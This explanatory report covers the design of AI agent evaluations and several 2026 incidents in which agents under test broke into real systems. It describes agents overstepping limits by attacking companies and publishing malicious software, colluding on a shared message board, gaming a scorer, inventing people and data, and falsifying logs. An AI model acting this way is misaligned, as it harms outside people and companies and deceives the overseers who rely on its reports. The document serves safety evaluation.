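After its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic built a simulated version of the tests to see how often the behaviour would recur. The model had to find a hidden piece of text in a common security exercise called capture the flag. The exercise was deliberately flawed so that the only solution lay outside its stated scope. An automated auditor simulated the internet and the people on it. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

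Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In its reasoning in every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that the people it encountered were bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating that they were in a simulation.

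The models were right that their surroundings were simulated, so this experiment can't distinguish a careful model from a reckless one. A careful model might take a step in an empty simulation that it would never take against a real company. A reckless model might take the same step because it decides that its surroundings are fake whenever that allows it to continue.

In every harmful run, the model said the setting was fake, so the harmful rate equals the share of runs in which it says this multiplied by the share of those runs in which it then does harm. Suppose a model calls the simulation fake in 60% of runs and does harm in half of those, for a harmful rate of 30%. If it would call a real setting fake only 2% of the time and still did harm in half of those runs, its harmful rate in real settings would be 1%. If it calls any setting fake once the task looks impossible, that rate could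 stay near 30%. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases because none of its runs took place in a real setting.

Records of the original incidents provide some of the missing evidence because their pages and responses came from the real internet. Anthropic showed individual responses from Mythos 5's incident to fresh copies of the model, without the task history. The copies were much more likely to read the responses as signs of a real system than the model had been during the run. Anthropic also replayed the incident with stronger evidence that the setting was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. These results make Mythos 5's claim that the setting was fake look at least partly like an excuse. Anthropic leaves the question more open for the two newer models. The same bias may explain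 their harmful runs, or the models may have correctly noticed flaws, such as supposedly human messages that read as if a language model had written them.

The percentages have other limits. The auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates. Nobody knows how often agents in ordinary use face a task with no permitted solution, although cybersecurity tests may contain many. The test that OpenAI was running when its agents broke out had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved.

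Results also varied widely between scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 did severe harm in 27% of the capture-the-flag runs but tried to leave its sandbox in 70% of runs in another simulated test. When Anthropic replayed single decisions from the original incidents, Opus 5 always held back at the chosen point in one incident and almost never did in another. The 31% figure for Opus 5 comes from one exercise with one auditor.

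Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has noticed that it is in a simulation, partly because some models also say they are in a simulation during real use. A model that drops its standards whenever it thinks nothing is real is dangerous if it cannot reliably tell what is real.

### The same model with its production software

The harness and its instructions are also part of the setting. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI later created an evaluation that measures how readily a model compromises out-of-scope systems during the same kind of task. OpenAI compared the light, generic instructions it normally uses for research models with the harness and instructions of Codex, its coding product. In preliminary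 experiments, the Codex set-up could reduce the rate of out-of-scope compromise to less than 1% of the baseline.

This figure is relative to the baseline rate, not a share of all runs. If the baseline rate were 40%, for example, the new rate would be below 0.4%. The words "can drop" suggest that OpenAI may not have seen such a large reduction in every condition.

OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. The Codex instructions encourage the model to stay within bounds, which may account for much of the effect. Claude Opus 4.7 likewise responded far more to signs that it lacked permission than to signs that its target was real. A familiar harness may also make the work look more like ordinary use. When Ahlqvist and colleagues put models in the harness of a real coding product, Sonnet 4.6 chose the test as more realistic 21%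 of the time, up from 9%. The increases for the other models were only one to three percentage points, so the familiar harness probably explains little of the effect.

An evaluator has to declare whether they are testing a model in a standard harness or a complete agent system. Zhu and colleagues argue that these two kinds of test measure different things and that their scores do not belong in one ranking. On that view, OpenAI's two conditions test two different systems that contain the same model.

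A test with bare instructions may therefore greatly overstate how often Codex users will see this behaviour. It can still be the right test for a developer who plans to use the model with a different harness. It also measures the rate that matters for the safety of the test itself, because the evaluator is about to run that configuration. An evaluator who finds a low rate in the production set-up and then uses research instructions for the next capability test no longer has evidence that the rate is low.

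Publishing both rates would be useful because a large difference would show developers that much of the product's safety depends on instructions that a customer might replace or that might drop out of the model's context during a long run. The three attacks that Mythos 5 carried out despite a direct prohibition in its summary are a reason not to rely on instructions alone, although that experiment used a different model and put the prohibition in an unusual place.

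### How live access can spoil a measurement

BrowseComp asks agents to find obscure facts by searching the live web, so a score depends partly on the search service and the state of the web that day. BrowseComp-Plus uses a fixed collection of checked documents instead. Zhu and colleagues recommend fixed or matched conditions for comparing models, but accept live conditions for testing complete systems. They also point out that giving every model the same search tool isn't enough, because the tool can return different pages. An evaluator can measure how much these differences matter by running the same agent on the live web and on saved copies from several dates.

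Test answers can also leak, because the web an agent searches may contain them as well as the evidence from which the agent should work them out. Anthropic corrected its published results for Claude Opus 4.6 after an improved check detected unintended solutions to 11 of BrowseComp's 1,266 problems, in a configuration where several agents worked together. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 problems, and the agents still solved eight. The score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

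This correction is small because the leak inflated the total by only three problems. The agents could find the answers to the other eight properly. The same check also flagged 11 problems for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the model solved only five of them after Anthropic removed the leaks, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Sonnet 4.6, the weaker model, therefore gained more from the leaks, which made the gap between the two models look slightly smaller.

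The corrections also depend on how well the check detects such cases, and Anthropic's original check missed these. A correct final answer doesn't show how the agent found it, so evaluators have to read the record of each search or have software do it. They also have to keep the blocked list up to date, since anyone can publish a new copy of the answers.

In other tests, looking up answers can cause much greater harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for solutions to their test. The unwanted access both harmed an outside company and spoiled the measurement of the agents' skill.

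### A claim is only as strong as its weakest support

These examples raise a practical question about how much an evaluator may conclude from a test that is realistic in some respects and unrealistic in others. Singh and colleagues propose a strict rule. The evaluator first writes down the claim and lists every feature of the test that the claim needs, meaning every feature whose failure alone would invalidate the argument. The evaluator then grades the evidence for each feature as absent, weak, moderate or strong. The lowest grade sets the limit on support for the claim:

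support for the claim ≤ lowest grade among the features it needs

Under this rule, the lowest grade sets the limit, so excellent record-keeping can't make up for an unrealistic user as it could in an average. Raising the limit requires improving the weakest feature, or both features if two tie for the lowest grade.

Singh and colleagues apply the rule to web agents tested on WebArena, which hosts its own websites, and ToolSandbox, which supplies simulated tools that remember earlier actions. Suppose an agent completes most of its tasks there and someone concludes that it is safe to use with real accounts. The tests can provide strong evidence in two respects, because researchers can record everything the agent does and repeat the conditions. If the tests leave out prompt injection and irreversible actions, they provide only weak evidence about attacks and real consequences. They provide no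 evidence that permission controls would limit what the agent could do with a real account. The claim that the agent is safe with real accounts therefore has no support, however high its score. The tests can still support the narrower claim that the agent completes these tasks with the tools it was given.

The rule guards well against the common mistake of running more tasks on the copied sites to support a claim about real accounts. A thousand more tasks would make the success rate more precise but add no evidence for that claim. The evaluator would learn more from checking the permission controls. If those controls reliably prevent an agent from sending or buying anything without approval, the evaluator can claim that they will stop the agent when it chooses badly, and no longer has to claim that it will always choose well.

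The rule is less helpful for deciding which features a claim needs. Someone testing an agent on a copy of the museum's site might leave out "the agent believes the site is real" because the task is a simple capability test. In a propensity test, leaving it out could remove the weakest feature and make the evidence look strong. Singh and colleagues forbid dropping a feature because its grade is inconvenient, but where no standard specifies the features, evaluators must still use their own judgement to choose them. They also warn that strong grades for every feature don't prove a claim, since features can interact in untested ways.

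The rule applies to a chain of necessary steps, not to separate lines of evidence, so a second test can sometimes support one that has a weak feature. Anthropic's replication used a simulation that models could recognise as one, which makes it weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would do harm in reality. The replays began with real material from the internet but covered only a few runs. Because these weaknesses are different, agreement between the two methods supports the conclusion about Mythos 5's biased reasoning more strongly than either does alone.

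An evaluator can learn more from a failure in an unrealistic test than from a pass. An agent that gives away a teacher's phone number on a crude copy of the museum's site has shown that it can make that mistake. One that keeps the number private might still give it out when a real volunteer writes back and asks for it.

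## What happened when agents under test reached real systems

Agents under test reached real people and companies in several experiments in 2026. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a service they had permission to use. Anthropic's agents got out through a connection that nobody had noticed was open. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. Another Anthropic agent was doing small tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which belonged to a police department.

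### A way out through a permitted service

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. According to *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, each task names a program and a real weakness in it. The agent has to use the weakness to retrieve a hidden flag, as in a capture-the-flag exercise. OpenAI prompted the models to pursue advanced attacks and switched off the filters that normally block such attacks (OpenAI, 2026). The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service that fetched the packages for them. They all shared one login to this service.

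In May, agents in training whose tasks depended on files they couldn't reach had already begun leaving each other notes on that service, and by 26 May some had used it to get onto the internet. In late June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym test took control of the service, and on 4 July it stopped working under the load. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7 July.

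The next round involved tens of thousands of agents, which OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

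OpenAI first explained the attack as a search for test solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and it led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They attacked a company largely to get around this check, which OpenAI had not built, as far as Wijk and colleagues know.

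OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public datasets and used login details left exposed online to access four accounts on four other services. The agents compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems, but OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

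### A connection left open by mistake

Anthropic counts four incidents in seven runs, including one that it found after publicly reporting the three break-ins described earlier. All of them happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a company that makes security tests for AI developers. The prompts described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems the agent could attack. The runs lasted from about 10 to 34 hours each.

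Four of the seven runs used the same exercise, whose fictional target happened to share a name with a real company. When Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach the fictional target, it attacked the real company's website. It took login details, reached a database with several hundred rows of real data, and deleted records. In all four runs, the model's reasoning showed at some point that it knew the system was real, but it carried on.

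Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in the public catalogue from which most Python programs are installed. The software was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new software, and the model used login details from that system to get into the company's database. According to Anthropic, the model had reasoned early in the run that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026.

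An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 systems and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the application had nothing to do with the exercise, but when Anthropic restarted the model from points in the same run, it usually continued the attack.

The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has examined it less closely, but says the model broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. If the harness had let the agent give up, the run might have ended harmlessly.

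### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI was comparing two simulated networks on which an agent has to complete a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. It did 122 runs across seven models. The agents had internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters. The prompt didn't tell agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people. AISI explains that it had not been clear beforehand that models with safety training needed such instructions.

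In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Most were part of one sustained effort by Mythos 5 to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent strangers messages and files, some containing malicious code. One agent left public notes offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

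The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, although it says some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. It also admits that several attempts came close to succeeding and that only people's vigilance stopped them. The maintainer and the others who dealt with the agent still lost time to an experiment they had not agreed to join.

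### Ordinary tasks on randomly chosen pages

The false tip to the Philadelphia police came from a test unrelated to hacking, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out. The restrictions, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, barred the agent from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting a form.

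On 18 July the agent reached a page about an unsolved murder that had a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area at the time. The page did not describe a perpetrator, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The agent left the name and contact boxes empty.

The tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. Fox 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* reports that the department requires a person to review every tip, so someone would probably have read it before a detective acted on it. The harm was small, but a more detailed tip with a plausible name attached could have wasted much more of the department's time or directed suspicion at an innocent person. The police learned of the tip nearly three months later, when Anthropic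 told them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the tip along with several milder intrusions. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on the tool it used to fetch pages. Some of the affected websites belonged to U.S. federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and considers these cases much less severe than its four security incidents.

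The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website, and that nobody processed them. These may be the forms that Haiku 4.5 submitted while expecting one more confirmation page, but Anthropic doesn't name the sites.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to what it calls persistence. Anderson's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* quotes the company as saying that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around the restriction instead of stopping. The police tip fits that explanation badly, because nothing was blocking the agent. It made up a harmful task for itself, and its instructions didn't cover that task.

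### Other cases that came to light in September

The most serious of the later disclosures concerns Australia. On 18 June, OpenAI asked an agent to find figures on Australian government spending on medicines. The agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* reports that it ran commands, retrieved internal files, login details and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the system. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached medical records. Agents' activity also affected three other government websites. The government learned of the incidents in September, and OpenAI apologised for its handling of them.

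The Australian break-in shows that an agent can attack a real system without being told to attack anything. Its task, during training, was to search for statistics. Anthropic had argued earlier that the behaviour in its four incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That may still be true of Claude with its safeguards on.

OpenAI's agents had also made roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German website for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers reconstructed the episode from the site's edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode.

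IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) summarises six further reports of unexpected behaviour that OpenAI published later that month. In one, a model looking for earnings figures in a California county used an access key it had found exposed online. It still couldn't get the figures, so it invented them. In another, a model had correctly answered a question about the sizes of lakes, but its instructions required a citation from the web, so it uploaded its own file to the internet and planned to cite that.

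Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had similar incidents and also reported them months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### What caused the incidents

The four main cases have some conditions in common, but no condition clearly applies to all of them.

| Condition | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's security tests | AISI | False police tip |
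|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permitted solution | Some tasks | Intended target out of reach in at least two incidents | Agent wrongly believed so in some runs | No |
| Filters off | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Scope unstated | Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Long runs | Yes | 10–34 hours | Activity over four days | Unknown |
| Shared services | Internal package service | No | Public notes on GitHub | No |

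The evidence on impossible tasks is the strongest. ExploitGym's 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents' reasoning also supports the connection. Wijk and colleagues found that agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had an impossible task.

An impossible task is not enough to cause an attack, and attacks can also happen without one. If OpenAI spread the tasks evenly over its tens of thousands of agents, several thousand had an unsolved task, but only about 1,200 joined the board. At AISI, some agents went out of scope in runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

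Hard tasks also tend to produce long runs, so the effects of difficulty and length are hard to separate. OpenAI gave its agents different budgets for reasoning and found that participation in the message board could rise with the budget. Because OpenAI set the budgets, this is better evidence than a comparison of runs that happened to be long or short. The simplest explanation is that a longer run gives an agent more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes this point about a model its own staff were using. All seven runs at Anthropic were long, so comparing them can't show the effect of length.

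Developers later tested the effect of the missing filters. The product filters would have prevented Anthropic's three break-ins, and the software that checks actions in its coding product would have blocked two of them. OpenAI's production checks would have flagged the ExploitGym runs. This is good evidence that the attacks could go ahead because the filters were off, but it doesn't explain why the models attempted them. A filter designed to catch cyberattacks would probably have let through a polite message to the police.

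The effect of leaving the scope unstated seems to depend on the model. Anthropic suggested in July that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had said clearly which systems it could attack. That is plausible for Opus 4.7, which is sensitive to signs that it lacks permission, but less so for Mythos 5, which sometimes attacked in a simulation even when directly told not to. At OpenAI, Wijk and colleagues found that agents realised the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical, but joined it because they thought it would help the other agents.

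Those agents worked together by using the shared package service to exchange login details and methods, and some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group achieved things that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. We don't know whether Hugging Face would have been safe without the message board, but Anthropic's agents broke into real companies even though each worked alone.

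The origin of the behaviour is even less certain. OpenAI found that cheating became more common during the training that produced its research model, and that the training had rewarded some successful cheats, so training is a likely cause. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Such reasoning did not become more common during the training runs it examined.

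### Why the rates cannot be compared

Anthropic's first review found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. AISI found out-of-scope actions in ten of 122 runs, or about one in 12. It would be a serious mistake to conclude from the ratio of these rates that AISI's agents misbehaved about 1,900 times as often.

Anthropic's total of 141,006 includes every run in which it thought Claude could have obtained internet access, but many of those runs may have had no working route to a real system. AISI, by contrast, gave every agent internet access. If only 600 of Anthropic's runs had had an open connection, for instance, the rate among those would have been 1%.

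The two organisations also counted different things. Anthropic counted runs in which an agent got into a real organisation's systems without permission. AISI counted out-of-scope actions, including attempts, and its most serious attempts failed. AISI's figure would be much lower, perhaps zero, under Anthropic's definition.

The models also differed. Nearly two thirds of AISI's runs used Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, whereas Anthropic's review included older and weaker models on many different tasks. The incidents within each set were not independent. Four of Anthropic's six runs resulted from the same accidental match between the names of a fictional company and a real one, and some of AISI's agents used material that earlier agents had left behind.

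Anthropic's first review missed a set of runs that included the fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million records found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Those records included training runs and tests unrelated to security, so the total can't be used to calculate a meaningful incident rate.

Comparisons within AISI's test are more informative, because all the models had internet access and no filters. Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. Notes left by earlier agents, or differences in which runs had the faulty prompt, may explain some of this gap.

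### Human error, test design or a misaligned model

The blame for each of these incidents could fall on at least two parties, the person or company that created the opening and the model that chose what to do with it. The dispute is mostly about how much the model deserves.

In July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its prompts had misled the models. In September, it withdrew much of that explanation and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now said that the models had shown bias in reasoning about whether the internet was real and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

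The evidence for the new account is strongest for Mythos 5. Several times, the model responded to signs that the internet was real by noting that its next step would work either way. When questioned afterwards, it was more willing to admit possible harm if told that no outside observer would see the answer. Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly recognised that a company was real but never seriously questioned whether it had permission to attack the company. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model had a goal of its own beyond the exercise.

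Others focus more on the companies that build the tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that all four incidents came from one vendor, and calls this "a problem in the evaluation supply chain". Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. A supply chain problem explains the open connection well, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real.

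AISI accepts some responsibility for its own incident. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It is also unsure when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. OpenAI calls its agents' actions misaligned but emphasises an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The Australian case involved a simple search for statistics, which suggests that this combination may not be necessary for such behaviour.

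Wijk and colleagues provide the main independent evidence, and it counts against treating the Hugging Face attack as purely a technical accident. They read agents' reasoning directly and found that agents knew they were exceeding their task. But their investigation had limits. They spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 very long records, and gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information. They say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge being aware that they might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in.

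The records are not entirely reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records they examined, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs or different kinds of tampering.

METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Under the agreement, METR can access records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees can share confidential information with it. That access could help establish whether the models' recklessness was already visible in earlier tests. AISI also plans an independent review with METR.

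## Deciding how much access an experiment needs

When AISI gave its agents open internet access in July 2026, it was following its standard practice for cybersecurity tests. Working from habit makes it easy to grant more access than a result needs. The alternative is to start from what the experiment should show and add access only where the result depends on it, in this order:

1. Write down the claim that the experiment should support.
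2. List the features of reality that the claim depends on.
3. Find the lowest level of access that has those features.
4. Estimate how much harm that level adds.
5. Decide, and set in advance what would stop the experiment and what would allow the next level.

### From a claim to a level of access

In the museum example, the claim "the agent handles school bookings well" is too vague to determine how much access the experiment needs. It could mean that the agent fills in forms correctly, that it finds the right museum, or that the museum ends up with a booking it can rely on.

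| Claim | What the claim depends on | Lowest sufficient level |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fills in every required box and leaves out the teacher's private number | A form that enforces its rules | Copy of the site in a container |
| The agent finds the museum's current contact form | Today's pages | Live reading |
| A volunteer understands the enquiry, and the agent copes with the reply | A real reader | Live writing, with approval |
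| Teachers can safely use the agent with their own email accounts | Real users, their accounts, and attackers | Supervised pilot, after attack tests in a sandbox |

AISI's test shows that the access an experiment needs depends on the exact claim being tested. To compare its two simulated networks, AISI needed the same tools on both, and a stored collection could probably have supplied most of them. But AISI also wants to know what a capable human attacker could do with the model, which requires much wider access because such an attacker has the whole internet. If AISI had tested the two claims separately, it could have used stored tools for most of the 122 runs and allowed open internet access only in a few closely monitored ones.

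An evaluator can sometimes include one real feature of a level of access without the rest of that level. The claim about the volunteer needs a real reader, but that reader can know about the experiment. Two museums might agree to receive enquiries from AI agents over the next month without being told which enquiries come from them. Their volunteers may read a little more carefully than usual, but this small loss of realism matters less than what volunteers would lose if they were included against their will.

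### Estimating the added harm

The next step is to work out how many runs at the chosen level are likely to harm somebody. A rough estimate is:

expected unstopped harmful runs = N × p × (1 − d)

N is the number of runs, p is the chance that a run includes a harmful out-of-scope action, and d is the chance that the evaluator stops the action in time, which depends mostly on monitoring.

AISI's test provides a rare published value of p for agents with open internet access. Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%. If an evaluator plans 100 similar runs and can stop nine out of ten harmful ones, about two will get through (100 × 0.21 × 0.1). Lowering the expected number to 0.1 requires a d of about 0.995, or missing one harmful run in 200. Even then, the chance that at least one gets through is roughly one in ten.

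The 21% figure is a weak estimate of p. Even if the 43 runs had been independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The runs weren't independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind, and all 43 came from a single evaluation whose prompt was sometimes faulty. The figure also counts every out-of-scope action, harmful or not. p might be much lower with a correct prompt and nothing left over from earlier runs, but it could just as well be higher on a harder task or with a more capable model.

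Closed tests can provide another estimate without putting outsiders at risk. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes Siren, a test that Anthropic published on 24 November. Six Claude models did routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful for the task outside the permitted area. Anthropic counted attempts to reach it separately from actual misuse of it. Mythos 5 misused it in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, while the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2 did so in between 0.6% and 1.6%. As at AISI, the models ran without the safeguards of released products.

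| Chance of harm in a run (p) | Unstopped runs per 100, no monitoring | Monitoring stops 90% | Monitoring stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21% (Mythos 5 at AISI) | 21 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| 12.7% (Mythos 5.1 in Siren) | 12.7 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 1.6% (top of the range for the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2 in Siren) | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 |

The similarity of Mythos 5's two rates, 21% and 25.8%, means little because the tasks were so different. Siren's rates are more useful for comparing models, since they don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use. Mythos 5's rate was at least 16 times that of Mythos 5.2, so an estimate made for one version can be far too high or too low for the next.

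The formula counts all harmful runs equally, so the evaluator still has to weight them by severity. Suppose that, on average, 10 of every 100 runs on the museum's live form send a confusing message that takes up ten minutes of a volunteer's time, and one makes a false booking that takes up three hours. The confusing messages take up 100 minutes in total and the false bookings 180, although false bookings are a tenth as common. If a person who approves each draft stops half of the confusing messages and nine in ten of the false bookings, the average total falls from 280 minutes to 68. The value of d therefore differs for each kind of harm, and a high value matters most for the most severe harms.

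Expected harm is a poor guide when the possible harm has no obvious upper limit. The malicious software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and nothing in the experiment would have kept it from running on 1,500. An evaluator should set a limit on how much harm a test could cause. If nothing besides the agent's good behaviour would keep a test within that limit, the test shouldn't run at that level of access, however small the expected harm looks.

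The number of live runs, N, is the easiest term to change. Expected harm rises in proportion to N, but precision improves only with its square root. Cutting 100 live runs to 25 doubles the margin of error and removes three quarters of the expected harm. The evaluator can do several hundred runs on a copy of the site and use the 25 live runs mainly to check how well results on the copy predict results on the real site.

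### What a clean record shows

Evaluators often observe no harmful runs, but after 300 harmless runs, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 1%.

If each run has a chance p of causing harm and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. When n is large, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 runs without harm, the upper bound is therefore about 1%.

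If an evaluator has completed n clean runs and plans another M, the expected number of unstopped harmful runs could be as high as 3M/n × (1 − d), where d is the share of harmful runs that monitoring stops. When n and M are both 300, that is three runs without monitoring. Lowering that number to 0.1 would take about 9,000 clean runs without monitoring, but the original 300 are enough if monitoring stops 97% of harmful runs. So past a few hundred runs, better monitoring usually helps more than a longer clean record.

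The 3/n bound applies only to runs like the ones already done. If an agent could only read pages, 300 clean runs show very little about what it would write to a volunteer. Most earlier runs therefore stop counting toward the bound when the agent moves up an access level, or when the model or harness changes. It makes sense to begin each new level with a small batch and a person approving every action. Thirty clean runs are still consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10%, which is tolerable only with that person there.

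Runs that share a cause provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. For example, four of the six runs that Anthropic found in its first review affected the same organisation. If 300 clean runs consist of ten tasks repeated 30 times, and harm depends mainly on the task, the runs are closer to ten independent observations than to 300. The upper bound on the rate of harm would then be about 26%.

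A review can also find no harm because its search was incomplete. Anthropic missed its fourth incident in that first review because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records. It discovered the gap only in August, while gathering records for METR. If a review finds only half of the harmful runs, the upper bound doubles to 6/n.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

On 27 June 2026, an OpenAI monitoring tool detected agents scanning the company's research network. OpenAI reports that responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop, and two weeks later agents in the next round were breaking into Hugging Face.

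The mistake is obvious now, but it was harder to see when someone had to choose between certainly disrupting a test and risking a danger that nobody had seen before. If OpenAI's monitors send an urgent alert and the teams on duty can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds to the alert.

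A good stopping rule therefore names an event, a person with the authority to act and a default. On the museum task, the event might be a message to anyone other than the museum, a complaint from a volunteer, or a failure of the monitor. Some events should end the whole batch, because their cause probably affects the other runs too. AISI ended every run of its evaluation within an hour of its alert. It disabled all users' access to the models later that day, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

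Before the first run, the plan should also set the conditions for moving to the next level of access, because a team that wants the next result will be tempted to treat a borderline one as good enough. For the museum, the plan might require 30 approved enquiries, a person reading every log, no draft rejected for a false statement, and no change of model. It should also state the purpose of the next level. If no plausible result there would change what anyone does, the evaluator should stay at the current level, even if the agent has made no mistakes.

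### People who never agreed to take part

The estimate so far doesn't account for who suffers the harm. The evaluator learns from a live test, but outsiders have to deal with the mistakes. In the January incident with Claude Opus 4.6, one outsider was affected without having a chance to refuse. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the agent viewed the personal information of someone connected with the organisation it attacked.

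Rules on research with people cover this situation poorly. In the United States, the main federal rules, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that the government funds or conducts, and many universities also apply them to other research. They require an ethics board to review research on human subjects, and in most cases the subjects have to consent. But they define a human subject as a person about whom a researcher obtains information. In a test of an agent, the researcher is studying the agent, so the volunteer who reads its message may not count as a subject. Either way, the rules usually don't cover a private company that tests its own model.

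Before anyone was testing agents on open-source projects, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed code to the maintainers of the Linux operating system to see whether they would catch it. The university's ethics board had concluded that this was not research on human subjects. The maintainers, who had spent their time reviewing the code, disagreed, and in 2021 they banned the university from contributing. AISI's agent later put another maintainer in much the same position, although AISI never intended it to.

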